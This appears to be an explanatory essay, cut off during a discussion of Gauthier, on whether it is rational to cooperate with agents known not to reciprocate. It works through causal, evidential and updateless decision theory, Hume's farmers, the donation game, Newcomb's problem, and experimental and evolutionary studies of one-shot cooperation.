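# Cooperating with agents known not to reciprocate: updateless and policy-level decision theory

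## The question and the decision theories behind it

Decision theory is the study of what it is rational for an agent to do, given what it wants and believes. Much of what decision theorists have written about cooperation concerns exchange, in which one agent gives something up to help another and gets something in return, or at least has a fair hope of it. When the other agent is a known non-reciprocator, the first can still give something up to help, but it has learned that it will get nothing back. The usual view is that a rational agent who does not care about the other should then not help. Several arguments from decision theory and moral philosophy oppose this view, for quite different reasons.

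David Hume described a case of this kind in the eighteenth century, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two neighbouring grain farmers, here called Ann and Ben, have corn that ripens a day apart, Ben's today and Ann's tomorrow. Both would gain if they worked together on both days, but neither is fond of the other. Ann expects that Ben won't help her tomorrow, because he will already have his harvest in and no further use for her, so she doesn't help him today. Ben doesn't help her either, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security", in Hume's words. Hume's farmer refuses to help because she knows she will get no help in return. The question is whether a rational agent in her position must also refuse.

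If Ann and Ben expected thirty more harvests side by side, Ann could help this year as an investment in getting help next year, and could stay at home the year after any year in which Ben did. The question is difficult only when she has no such reason to help, so suppose they meet once, with nobody watching whose good opinion either of them will need later.

### The donation game

Game theorists model such cases with the donation game. Each of two players either gives the other 5 or takes 2 for itself, and in the basic version neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first, then Ben's.

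| | Ben gives | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Ann takes** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent cooperates by giving and defects by taking. It reciprocates when it returns a benefit to an agent that gave it one, or when it gives a benefit because the other agent gives or would give one.

In its general form, which *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* (2015) credits to Sigmund, a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*, and a defector pays and gives nothing. The table above uses *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, with 2 added to every payoff so that none is negative, which changes no comparison between acts. Whenever *b* > *c* > 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950 and that Albert Tucker later presented as a story about two prisoners.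 A prisoner's dilemma is defined by the order of its payoffs. A lone defector does best (7), then two cooperators (5 each), then two defectors (2 each), and a lone cooperator does worst (0).

If Ben gives, Ann gets 7 by taking and 5 by giving. If Ben takes, she gets 2 by taking and 0 by giving. Game theorists say that taking *strictly dominates* giving, because she gets 2 more by taking whatever Ben does. Ann only needs to know her own payoffs to see this, not whether Ben is rational, kind or paying attention.

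Learning what Ben will do therefore doesn't affect the argument, since Ann has already made the comparison separately for each thing he might do. Anyone who finds dominance conclusive needs no separate rule for known defectors, because they will also defect against a known cooperator. The question about non-reciprocators arises only for people who think there is, at least sometimes, a good reason to give in this game that the dominance argument misses. They have to ask whether that reason still holds once Ann knows that Ben will take.

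Such a reason is worth looking for because Ben can go through the same argument as Ann, and if both follow it, they each get 2 when they could have had 5. Every gift takes 2 from the giver and brings the receiver 5, so it raises the total by 3 no matter what the receiver does. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), which uses the donation game as its benchmark, derives the same result for whole populations, where the average payoff rises linearly with the share of cooperative acts. On the table's scale, it rises from 2 when nobody gives to 5 when everybody does. So a gift to somebody who gives nothing back still raises the total, even though the giver loses by it.

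All this depends on what the numbers stand for. If they were sums of money, and Ann valued each unit Ben received at some fraction *k* of a unit of her own, then giving would cost her 2 and bring her 5*k*. For any *k* above 0.4 she would do better to give, whatever Ben did, and she would have no dilemma. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained that the usual illustrations obscure this point. They describe the payoffs as years in prison or dollars, and since most people care somewhat about a fellow prisoner, readers picture a milder game than the one in the table. His substitute sets humanity against an alien agent that values only paperclips. The two must share a substance that can cure a fatal disease or make more paperclips. Humanity saves two billion lives if both sides cooperate, three billion if it alone defects, one billion if both defect, and none if it alone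 cooperates. Few readers feel sympathy for the other player here, so the temptation to defect is as strong as the numbers imply. The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment on the essay that game theory courses already teach the right rule, that the entries sum up everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate, but that students tend to misunderstand it.

The payoffs in the table follow that rule. They already include whatever Ann feels for Ben, and she still ranks 7 above 5 and 2 above 0. If she would gladly work in his field because she likes him, the table has the wrong numbers for her case. Including her feelings in the payoffs separates helping out of care from helping for strategic reasons, which can look the same from outside. Someone who helps out of care acts for the other person's good, while someone who helps strategically acts for her own ends, which need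 not be selfish. She helps because of what her help causes or indicates, or because it belongs to a way of acting that serves those ends. Helping those who cannot repay it needs a defence from decision theory only when the help is strategic, and whether such help can ever be rational is the harder question.

### Causes and evidence

Dominance arguments can go wrong. In a standard example, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she should not study. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz gives passing a value of 5 if she doesn't study and 1 if she does, and failing a value of −2 if she doesn't study and −8 if she does. Not studying is therefore better whether she passes or fails. But she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 per cent chance if she does not. Weighted by those chances,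 studying is worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Her mistake was to treat passing and failing as independent of whether she studied.

Everybody agrees about the student. The disagreement is over what "independent" should mean, and it divides the two main schools of decision theory. Both tell an agent to multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. They take different probabilities:

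- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The value of an act *A* is the sum, over all the states *S* the world might be in, of P(*S* would hold if the agent did *A*) × U(*A* and *S*).
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** choose the act that, taken as evidence, gives the highest expected value. The value of *A* is the sum of P(*S*, given that the agent does *A*) × U(*A* and *S*).

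The two sums give the same result for the student, because studying makes her more likely to pass and is also good evidence that she will.

EDT and CDT lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put in the million only if it forecast that the agent would take the opaque box alone. In Schwarz's version, the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time. An agent who takes one box then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000. An agent who takes both has an expected payoff of 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000, or $51,000. Under EDT, the agent takes one box. Under CDT, it takes both, because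 its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

One-boxers argue that their choice gets better results, since nearly all of them leave with a million and nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but buying an expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. They add that a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise the agent to take both boxes, whatever she saw. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, which defends the causal side, calls one-boxing "auspicious" (a good sign) and two-boxing "efficacious", and holds that a rational agent should prefer efficacy when the two conflict.

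Schwarz sets an exercise on Newcomb's problem that bears closely on known defectors. Suppose the predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless it pays £100,000. An agent that follows EDT should pay. If it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and its taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. If it pays, it will take only the opaque box and can expect about £850,000 after the fee. The agent has an evidential reason to leave the £1,000 only while it doesn't know what the predictor did, and it can foresee losing that reason if it looks.

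The farmers' problem is closely related to Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) imagined two prisoners who can each take or decline a thousand dollars. If one declines, the other receives a million. This is the donation game with larger sums. For each prisoner it is also Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Each can take or leave a sure thousand, but nothing he does now can affect whether he receives the million.

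In the donation game, let *p* be Ann's probability that Ben gives. Under CDT, giving is worth 5*p* to her and taking is worth 5*p* + 2, so she takes, whatever *p* is. Under EDT, she needs the probability *q* that Ben gives if she gives, and the probability *r* that he gives if she takes. Giving is then worth 5*q* and taking 5*r* + 2, so she gives when *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.4. If Ben thinks so much like her that she is 80 per cent confident he will do whatever she does, giving is worth 4 and taking 3. Lewis worked out how reliably one player's choice must predict the other's before the theories disagree. With a thousand against a million, the threshold is 50.05 per cent, barely better than chance, and with 2 against 5 it is 70 per cent. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the players were.

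These formulas also show why being certain that Ben will take differs from thinking it very likely. Suppose Ann is 99 per cent sure that she herself will take. She thinks that if she takes, Ben certainly will too, and that if she gives, there is a 90 per cent chance that he will give. Overall she is then 99.1 per cent sure that Ben will take. Yet under EDT giving is worth 4.5 to her and taking only 2, because nearly all her confidence about Ben comes from her confidence about herself. If she is instead certain that Ben will take, whichever act she chooses, and both acts are still open to her, then *q* and *r* are both zero. Giving is worth 0 and taking is worth 2, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking. When people say that somebody "knows" the other will defect, they often mean only that she thinks it very likely, as in the first case, and an argument for cooperation that works in that case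 may fail when she is certain.

### Policies, priors and predictors

Ann became certain by learning about Ben. The probabilities she held before that are her *prior*, and to *update* is to replace them in light of new information. Suppose a coin lands on one side four times out of five, and each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. The prior probability of heads on any toss is one half. After one toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next is 0.68, although the first toss did not affect the second. CDT and EDT, as ordinarily applied, both use the updated probabilities. Updating seems sensible, since it is hard to see why an agent should ignore what it knows, but it also removes the evidential reason for giving once Ben's choice is known.

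A *policy*, unlike a single act, is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. In the case of Hume's farmers, Ann chooses today whether to help Ben, and Ben chooses tomorrow whether to help her, knowing what she did. Ben can have any of four policies: help regardless, stay at home regardless, do as Ann did, or do the opposite. Suppose Ann can tell which policy he has and does what is best for herself given it. If Ben's policy is to stay at home regardless, she stays at home too and he gets 2. If it is to do as she did, she helps, he helps her back, and he gets 5. Under either of the other two, she does best by staying at home while he works for her, and he gets 0. Ben's best policy is therefore to do as Ann did. But that policy requires an act that is not the best one considered by itself, because on the second morning his corn is already in, and he would get 7 by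 staying at home and 5 by helping.

Causal decision theorists acknowledge this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory, it is rational for someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though the act of taking one box remains irrational. Other theorists find it odd that a rational agent must train itself to act irrationally, and they assess policies or procedures instead of single acts. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior and then follows it, whatever it has since learned. In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

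Both proposals rely heavily on *predictors*, agents that act on an accurate forecast of what another agent does or would do. Ann was one a moment ago, when she could tell what Ben's policy was. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is more or less science fiction, but Lewis showed how little the idea requires. The forecast can come after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it, and nobody has to think of it as a forecast. The best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of that person in a replica of the predicament and watch. Lewis allowed for replicas of many kinds and qualities, from an atom-for-atom duplicate to beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same position. Human beings are poor replicas of one another, though people often guess correctly what their neighbours will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry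 on the prisoner's dilemma adds that firms and countries may be easier to predict than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public.

### Four ways of giving nothing back

Why Ben will not help makes no difference to what CDT recommends, but it can determine what theories that assess policies recommend. The description "known not to reciprocate" covers at least four kinds of agent.

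- **The unconditional defector** takes whatever the other player is like. Ben has never lifted a hand for anyone, and no fact about Ann would change that.
- **The predicting defector** takes because it forecast that the other would take. Ben gladly works for neighbours who would work for him, has judged that Ann is not one of them, and stays at home.
- **The agent unable to repay** lacks the means, through weakness, distance, death or the fall of a coin, but would have helped had the roles been reversed. Ben broke his leg this morning; if Ann had broken hers, he would have brought in her corn.
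- **The agent that has already given** has conferred its benefit and has no more to confer. Ben brought in Ann's corn yesterday and emigrates next week, and his own crop is still standing.

Under CDT Ann stays at home in all four cases, because nothing she does now will bring her anything from Ben. EDT gives the same answer about each Ben taken by himself, provided that Ann is certain of what he does or has done. (If her choice is also evidence about what other people will do for her, the sum is larger and may come out differently.)

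Once Ann assesses policies, her reasons for helping Ben differ from case to case. If he is an unconditional defector, a policy of helping gains her nothing from him, since he would take from her whether or not she was helpful. The predicting defector stays at home because of what he expects of her, so he might have acted differently if her policy had been different. But if Ann now goes out and helps him, she makes false the forecast on which he acted, and it is not obvious what an agent should conclude from being in a position to do that. In the broken-leg case, the answer depends on whether Ann may still count the possibility that the leg could have been hers. A policy of helping whichever neighbour is hurt looks good before she knows who it will be, but looks like a pure loss once she knows it is Ben. The Ben who has already brought in her corn may have done so because he foresaw that she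 would bring in his. If so, he would not have helped an Ann who was going to stay at home. If he would have helped her anyway, her policy did nothing to earn the help, and that argument for working in his field no longer applies.

Ann may not know which of these agents she is dealing with. She can easily see a broken leg or a harvest that is already in the barn. But the unconditional defector and the predicting one behave identically towards her, so she could be certain that Ben will not come without knowing whether he would have come if she were a different kind of agent.

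## Correlated choices, and what is left once the other's choice is known

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in his *Scientific American* column that rational players of a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, provided they know that they reason alike. If Ann and Ben both follow the dominance argument, they get 2 each. Hofstadter thought that players clever enough to follow it should also notice that they will both accept whichever argument is correct, and should use this fact in working out which one that is. He called this way of thinking *superrationality*. In the donation game it goes as follows:

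1. Ann and Ben face the same problem. They have the same options and payoffs, and neither knows what the other will do.
2. Both reason perfectly, and the problem has one right answer, so both will reach it, as two good mathematicians would.
3. Each knows that this is true of them both, and may use it in deciding.
4. Either both of them will give, then, or both will take.
5. Each gets 5 if both give and 2 if both take.
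6. The right answer is therefore to give.

As it stands, the argument doesn't apply to Hume's farmers, because Ben chooses second and knows what Ann did. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to extend superrationality to games in which the players' positions differ.

Game theorists agree that Ann and Ben will reach the same answer, and they think that answer is to take. They dispute how Ann may use this fact. Suppose taking is the right answer. Then Ben will take, and if Ann gave, she would be making a mistake that Ben did not share, and would get 0. Hofstadter's argument works only if Ann may test each answer by asking what would happen if it were the right one for both of them. Causal decision theorists see no reason to allow that test, since her answer has no effect on his.

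Some critics call superrationality magical thinking, as though Ann's giving could make Ben give. Hofstadter replied that nothing needs to pass between the players, because both reach the same conclusion by the same logic. He also thought it misleading to speak of "choice" while a player is still trying to figure something out. His reply answers the charge of magic, but it doesn't explain why Ann should rank her options by what they would imply about Ben. Under EDT, she should do so because her act is evidence about his.

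Superrational players share a rule for choosing because it serves each of them, not out of special kindness. If Ann knows that Ben follows the dominance argument, she can no longer assume that they reason alike, so she takes. Players who share a rule don't always perform the same act. If Ann and Ben both give with probability *x*, each can expect 2 + 3*x*, so in this game they do best to give for certain. But if a lone taker got 20 instead of 7, they would do best to give with a probability of about 62 per cent each, because a mismatch would be so valuable. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. If all twenty are superrational, each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends a telegram only on a 1.

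### How much correlation is enough

Hofstadter's players are certain to match, but EDT doesn't need anything so strong. Giving is worth 5*q* to Ann and taking 5*r* + 2, where *q* and *r* are, as before, the probabilities that Ben gives if she gives and if she takes. She should therefore give when

*q* − *r* > 2/5.

In a donation game with cost *c* to the giver and benefit *b* to the receiver, the threshold is *c*/*b*, so a weaker correlation is enough when the benefit is large relative to the cost.

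Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, and this has some odd results. Here are four versions of Ben:

| Ben | *q* | *r* | *q* − *r* | Value of giving | Value of taking | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up with Ann | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.75 | 3.25 | Giving |
| Comes from the next valley | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.50 | Taking |
| Helps nearly everyone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4.75 | 6.50 | Taking |
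| Seldom helps anyone | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 2.10 | Giving |

The Ben who grew up with Ann is above the threshold, and the one from the next valley is below it. The last two rows are more surprising, because under EDT Ann takes from a neighbour who is almost sure to help her and gives to one who probably won't. The generous Ben will almost certainly help whatever she does, so her choice is little evidence about his. The grudging Ben probably won't help even if she gives, but he almost certainly won't if she takes. EDT can therefore recommend cooperating with someone who rarely helps, as long as the other's choice is still unknown and one's own is good enough evidence about it.

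### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, divides the reasons for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma into three. In his example, two civilisations meet through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a game in which cooperating exposes the player to a 1 per cent risk of death, and defecting exposes the other player to a 2 per cent risk. This is a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so the threshold is one half.

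*Kindness*, *K*, is how much a player values the other's survival compared with their own. Someone who values it more than half as much should cooperate whatever the other does. *Correlation*, *C*, is how much a player's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates because the two make decisions in similar ways. *Reciprocity*, *R*, is how much it raises that probability through the other player's forecast. If the other forecasts well and cooperates only with people it expects to cooperate, a player's cooperation is evidence that the other predicted it and so cooperated too. Christiano compares this to an ordinary sale, in which a shopkeeper has a policy of handing over a toaster for a dollar because customers would not pay without that policy.

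His rule is to cooperate when *K* + *C* + *R* exceeds the threshold, which is 2/5 for Ann and Ben. The numbers in the payoff table must now represent only what each player receives, not any feelings about the other, because *K* already covers those. If Ann has *K* = 0.1, *C* = 0.15 and *R* = 0.2, none of her reasons would be enough alone, but together they come to 0.45, so she should give. The rule favors cooperation slightly too much, because it leaves out that Ann, if she cares about Ben, also minds a little that he loses 2 by giving. This matters only when she cares about him a good deal and their choices are also strongly linked.

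Correlation and reciprocity look alike in the formula, but they come from different facts about the other player. If that player is a duplicate of Ann who has never thought about what she will do, their choices are correlated but the duplicate isn't reciprocating. A stranger unlike Ann who has judged her accurately, and who helps only people who help, provides reciprocity without correlation. The same stranger would provide neither if he predicted her choice perfectly and took whatever he foresaw her doing.

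Similarity and prediction can be hard to separate in practice. People form habits for dealing with others from past experience, and such a habit works as a rough forecast of how the next person will behave. Whether that counts as similarity or prediction depends on where one draws the line, but the combined effect of the two is the same either way.

Christiano doubts that either amounts to much between real strangers. He thinks *C* is probably above zero but may be tiny, because once a player has seen how other people behave in such games, their own choice adds little to what they know. *R* requires much better forecasting than people can manage, although computer programs that read one another's code may come closer. (He also argues that kindness and correlation can reinforce each other across a very large universe.)

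### What Ann loses by learning

Now suppose Ben is a near copy of Ann, and his choice matches hers 99 times in 100. Before she knows what he has done, giving is worth 4.95 to her and taking 2.05, so EDT recommends giving. Then she learns for certain that he has taken. Both *q* and *r* are now zero, so she takes. She would also take if his choice matched hers 999 times in 1,000.

She and Ben still resemble each other, but the resemblance is now evidence about her choice rather than his. If she had thought herself as likely to give as to take, learning that Ben took should make her 99 per cent sure that she will take too. If she gave, they would be the one mismatched pair in a hundred, and Ben would still have taken. Hofstadter's argument also fails, because she and Ben no longer face the same problem now that she knows his choice, which he made without knowing hers.

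Ann also takes if she learns that Ben has given, since she then gets 7 by taking and 5 by giving. Under EDT she therefore takes whichever choice she hears he made, and gives if she hears nothing. Before any news arrives, she can expect 4.95 if she will never hear his choice, but only 2.05 if she will, assuming that their choices match just as closely in that case. She should pay up to 2.90 to avoid hearing it, much as the agent in Schwarz's exercise should pay not to see into the opaque box.

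Causal decision theorists think EDT goes wrong by counting the correlation between her choice and the other's as a reason to give. Under CDT, she would take whether or not she knew the other's choice, so she would never pay to avoid free information. A defender of updateless decision theory would say that she was right to give while she didn't know the other's choice, and that her only mistake was letting the news change her policy.

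Only kindness is left of Christiano's three reasons. Ben's choice doesn't change how much Ann values a unit of his harvest, unless it makes her like him less. Correlation and reciprocity are both differences between probabilities, and those differences are now zero, so the rule for an updating agent facing a known defector is to give if *K* is above 2/5. The rule is the same whether the defector is predicting or unconditional. The predicting Ben might have helped a different Ann, but an updating agent takes his refusal as settled.

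All this assumes that Ann is certain. Suppose instead that she and Ben make the same choice nine times in ten, and that another neighbour tells her Ben has taken. This neighbour is right nine times in ten, whatever Ben did and whatever Ann is going to do. Out of 100 cases in which Ann gives, Ben also gives in 90, and the neighbour wrongly reports that he took in 9 of those. Ben takes in the other 10, and the neighbour correctly reports it in 9. Half of the 18 reports that he took are false, so *q* is 0.5. Out of 100 cases in which Ann takes, there is 1 false report and 81 true ones, so *r* is about 0.01. Giving is worth 2.5 and taking about 2.06. If Ann started out equally likely to give or take, she is now 90 per cent sure that Ben took, and giving is still the better choice under EDT.

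If the neighbour is right 95 per cent of the time, *q* falls to 0.32, giving is worth about 1.6 against 2.03 for taking, and she should take. Giving is the better choice only if the neighbour is right less than about 93 per cent of the time. Her evidential reason to give weakens as the report gets more reliable, but it disappears only when the report cannot be wrong. Until then, Ben may have given, and her own giving is evidence that he did.

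How much of Ann's evidential reason is left depends on what she could still learn about Ben's choice from her own, given everything else she knows, and not only on how sure she is that he took. Suppose she knows that he rolls a ten-sided die every morning and helps his neighbour only if it comes up 1. She is 90 per cent sure that he took, as she was after the less reliable report. But now she learns nothing about his choice from her own, so *q* and *r* are both 0.1 and her evidential reason is gone.

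### How people choose when they know

An experiment can show whether a reason that philosophers describe influences anyone's choices, and sometimes whether people who appear to follow that reason are doing something else. Because people make systematic mistakes, their choices aren't direct evidence of what a rational agent should do.

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, compared people's choices when they knew the other player's choice and when they did not. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) gives the main figures. Eighty people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas on a computer for real payoffs, each game against a different unknown player, without hearing how the games turned out. They cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when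 they did not know the other's choice.

Many of the participants therefore behaved as EDT recommends for Ann, defecting when they learned the other player's choice, whichever it was, and cooperating when they didn't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if someone prefers X to Y knowing that an event occurred, and also knowing that it did not, then "X should be preferred to Y even when it is not known" whether it occurred (Tversky 1992, *Decision Under Conflict*).

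Later experiments found the same pattern, though often a weaker one. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they believed the other would do, instead of telling them the other's choice. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, reported Croson's results alongside those of Li and Taplin and of their own experiment. The table below converts the defection rates they reported into cooperation rates.

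| Experiment | Other defects | Other cooperates | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson (players' own beliefs) | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

In every row, the last column is higher than both of the others, but by only two points in Croson's and six in Li and Taplin's. If people who didn't know the other's choice guessed it and then acted as they would on knowing it, the last column would fall between the other two.

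One explanation, which Shafir and Tversky called quasi-magical thinking, is close to Hofstadter's argument. A player assumes that the opponent reasons similarly and will make the same choice, so the options seem to be both cooperating or both defecting. Once the opponent's choice is known, that comparison no longer matters. The experiment by Busemeyer and colleagues makes this explanation harder to accept in its simplest form. Their 88 students knew they were playing against computer agents, yet the cooperation rate still rose from 9 or 16 per cent when the opponent's choice was known to 34 per cent when it was not. The students could have thought of a program as like-minded, but that seems unlikely, and concern for the opponent's welfare is even less likely.

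Another experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it involved no opponent. Shafir and colleagues describe 98 students who imagined having already played one round of a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Offered a second round, 69 per cent accepted if they had won the first and 59 per cent if they had lost it, but only 36 per cent accepted if they did not yet know the result. Choosing to play again is not evidence about whether the first round was won, so EDT does not explain the drop. Their explanation is that people want a definite reason for what they do. Someone who won can afford to lose, and someone who lost wants to get even, but someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason clearly in mind.

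When the experimenters raised both first-round results by $400, so that nobody could end up behind, the drop disappeared, and 73 per cent of those who did not know their first-round result accepted. Something similar could happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where the reasons for competing may become more compelling when the other's choice is known and the outcome depends on the player alone. Players could then behave as EDT recommends without treating their choices as evidence about anything.

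The experiments also cannot settle whether the 37 per cent made a mistake, because people who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about the sure-thing principle. Anyone who accepts the principle without qualification will say that the 37 per cent were mistaken. A defender of EDT will reply that the principle is safe only when the agent's act is no evidence about the event, and will cite the student who decided not to study because she would be better off idle whether she passed or failed. The experiments do show fairly clearly that cooperation has little appeal to people who have been told that the other player defected. In the two experiments with the lowest rates of cooperation, these people defected in at least 91 per cent of their choices.

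Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, found that empathy can make people more likely to cooperate with a known defector. They placed 60 undergraduate women in a single prisoner's dilemma in which each knew, before choosing, that the other player had already defected. The experimenters led some of the women to feel empathy for the other player, and 45 per cent of these cooperated. Among the rest, 5 per cent did, close to the 3 per cent in Shafir and Tversky's experiment.

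Batson and Ahmad tested the idea that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other person's welfare. By empathy they meant what the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) calls empathic concern, an emotion such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness felt for someone in need. That motive doesn't depend on the other's cooperation, so a defection need not remove it. In Christiano's terms, the experimenters raised *K* when *C* and *R* were already zero, and this was enough for nearly half of these women to cooperate. One experiment with 60 women is a small basis for a general estimate, but the difference is large and in the direction expected if kindness is the reason to cooperate that remains once the other's choice is known.

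The women who cooperated were not necessarily making a sacrifice by their own standards. Batson and Ahmad describe a conflict between self-interest and altruism, and treat the payoffs in the game as what each player gets for herself. On the stricter reading, in which payoffs include everything a player cares about, a woman who cared enough to cooperate was no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and she had a good but non-strategic reason to help a known defector.

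### Generosity that evolved under uncertainty

People often cooperate in anonymous games they will play only once, and one explanation is that they are never entirely sure a meeting will be the only one. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, illustrate the idea with a tired traveller who refuses to share a cab with a stranger at an airport. At a job interview the next day, the stranger turns out to be the department chair. The traveller lost a job by refusing, when sharing would have been only a small inconvenience even if the two had never met again.

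Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, built this imbalance into a simulation. In each generation, 500 agents formed pairs, and each pair played either a single prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one. The agents didn't know which game they were in, but each saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games. The two ranges overlapped, so any number could be misleading. Agents that cooperated played tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move. Agents that defected did so in every round. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

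In one set of simulations, the agents calculated the probabilities correctly and formed the "belief" that a game was one-shot whenever that was more likely than not. How often they cooperated when they held this belief could evolve, and it started near zero. Benefits were three times as large as costs, and half of all games were one-shot. When a one-shot belief had a 16 per cent chance of being wrong, the agents evolved to cooperate on 87 per cent of the occasions they held it if repeated games averaged 5 rounds, and on 96 per cent if they averaged 10. When the chance of error was 7 per cent and repeated games averaged 10 rounds, the figure was 47 per cent.

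These agents can expect to gain by cooperating, even though they look as though they know that nothing will come back to them. Suppose there is a 7 per cent chance of error about whether the game is one-shot, and a gift takes 1 from the giver and brings the partner 3. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 20 each, while an agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat player gets 3. If the partner is willing to cooperate, cooperating therefore gains 17 when the game turns out to be repeated and loses 1 when it does not. The expected gain is 7 per cent of 17, or 1.19, and the expected loss is 93 per cent of 1, or 0.93.

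CDT would recommend cooperating here too, because the first gift may cause the partner to go on giving. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) reached a similar conclusion about this kind of model, finding that selection leads to behaviour "perfectly consistent with an unbiased rational benchmark." Generosity in the simulation has a small chance of bringing a large return, but an agent that was certain the game was one-shot would have no future return to gain by giving.

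The model's results also depend heavily on which strategies the agents can use. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran it with all 750 original combinations of settings. He got much the same results when the only strategies were tit-for-tat and permanent defection. He then added a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. He also replaced permanent defection with a strategy that defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and goes on cooperating until the partner defects. With these changes, one-shot cooperation virtually disappeared, and the agents evolved to defect in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the game would continue.

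Zefferman also analysed the case where agents have no information about the game's length, which is where uncertainty should help cooperation most. A population of tit-for-tat players could resist permanent defectors in about 85 per cent of the 250 combinations of settings, but it could not resist his mixture of forgiving and hesitant strategies in any of them. He concluded that repeated dealings can lead to many patterns of behaviour, and that humans are more likely to have evolved a readiness to learn the norms of whatever group they are born into.

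Delton and Krasnow replied that their model already predicts this result. With Zefferman's mixture of strategies, the best opening move in a long relationship is to defect, since the partner will forgive it. An agent that mistakes a long relationship for a single meeting then loses nothing, so the imbalance that was supposed to produce generosity disappears. This is a fair answer, but it narrows the original claim. Uncertainty about a relationship's length produces generosity to strangers if defecting first would spoil a long relationship, and the simulations cannot show how often that was true for early humans. *Super-additive cooperation* calls the evolutionary origin of one-shot cooperation "a highly contentious puzzle", and finds that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation on its own when players can vary how much they give.

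Even if Delton and Krasnow are right about human history, their explanation does not justify helping someone who is known not to reciprocate. A disposition can benefit an agent on average across many uncertain meetings and still leave it worse off when it is certain that the other will not reciprocate. If humans inherited such a disposition, it may explain why refusing a stranger feels wrong even when nothing can come of helping. An advocate of one-shot cooperation who appeals to that feeling would still need to argue that it is a good guide in such a case. The generosity that evolved in the simulations was also generosity towards strangers. A tit-for-tat player gives to a partner it knows nothing about and stops as soon as the partner defects.

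## Policies that cooperate only with cooperators

A tit-for-tat player needs a previous round to copy, and in a single meeting Ann has none. But if she can tell what sort of agent Ben is, she can follow a similar rule and help only people who would help her. The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on such a rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his terms, a *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act that best satisfies its own preferences, so it takes in the donation game. A *constrained maximizer* gives if it expects the other player to give too, and takes otherwise.

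Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that a constrained maximizer asks what combination of acts the players would have agreed on if they could have bargained and bound themselves to the result. In the donation game, they would have agreed that both should give, so Ann gives, provided she has assurance that Ben will too.

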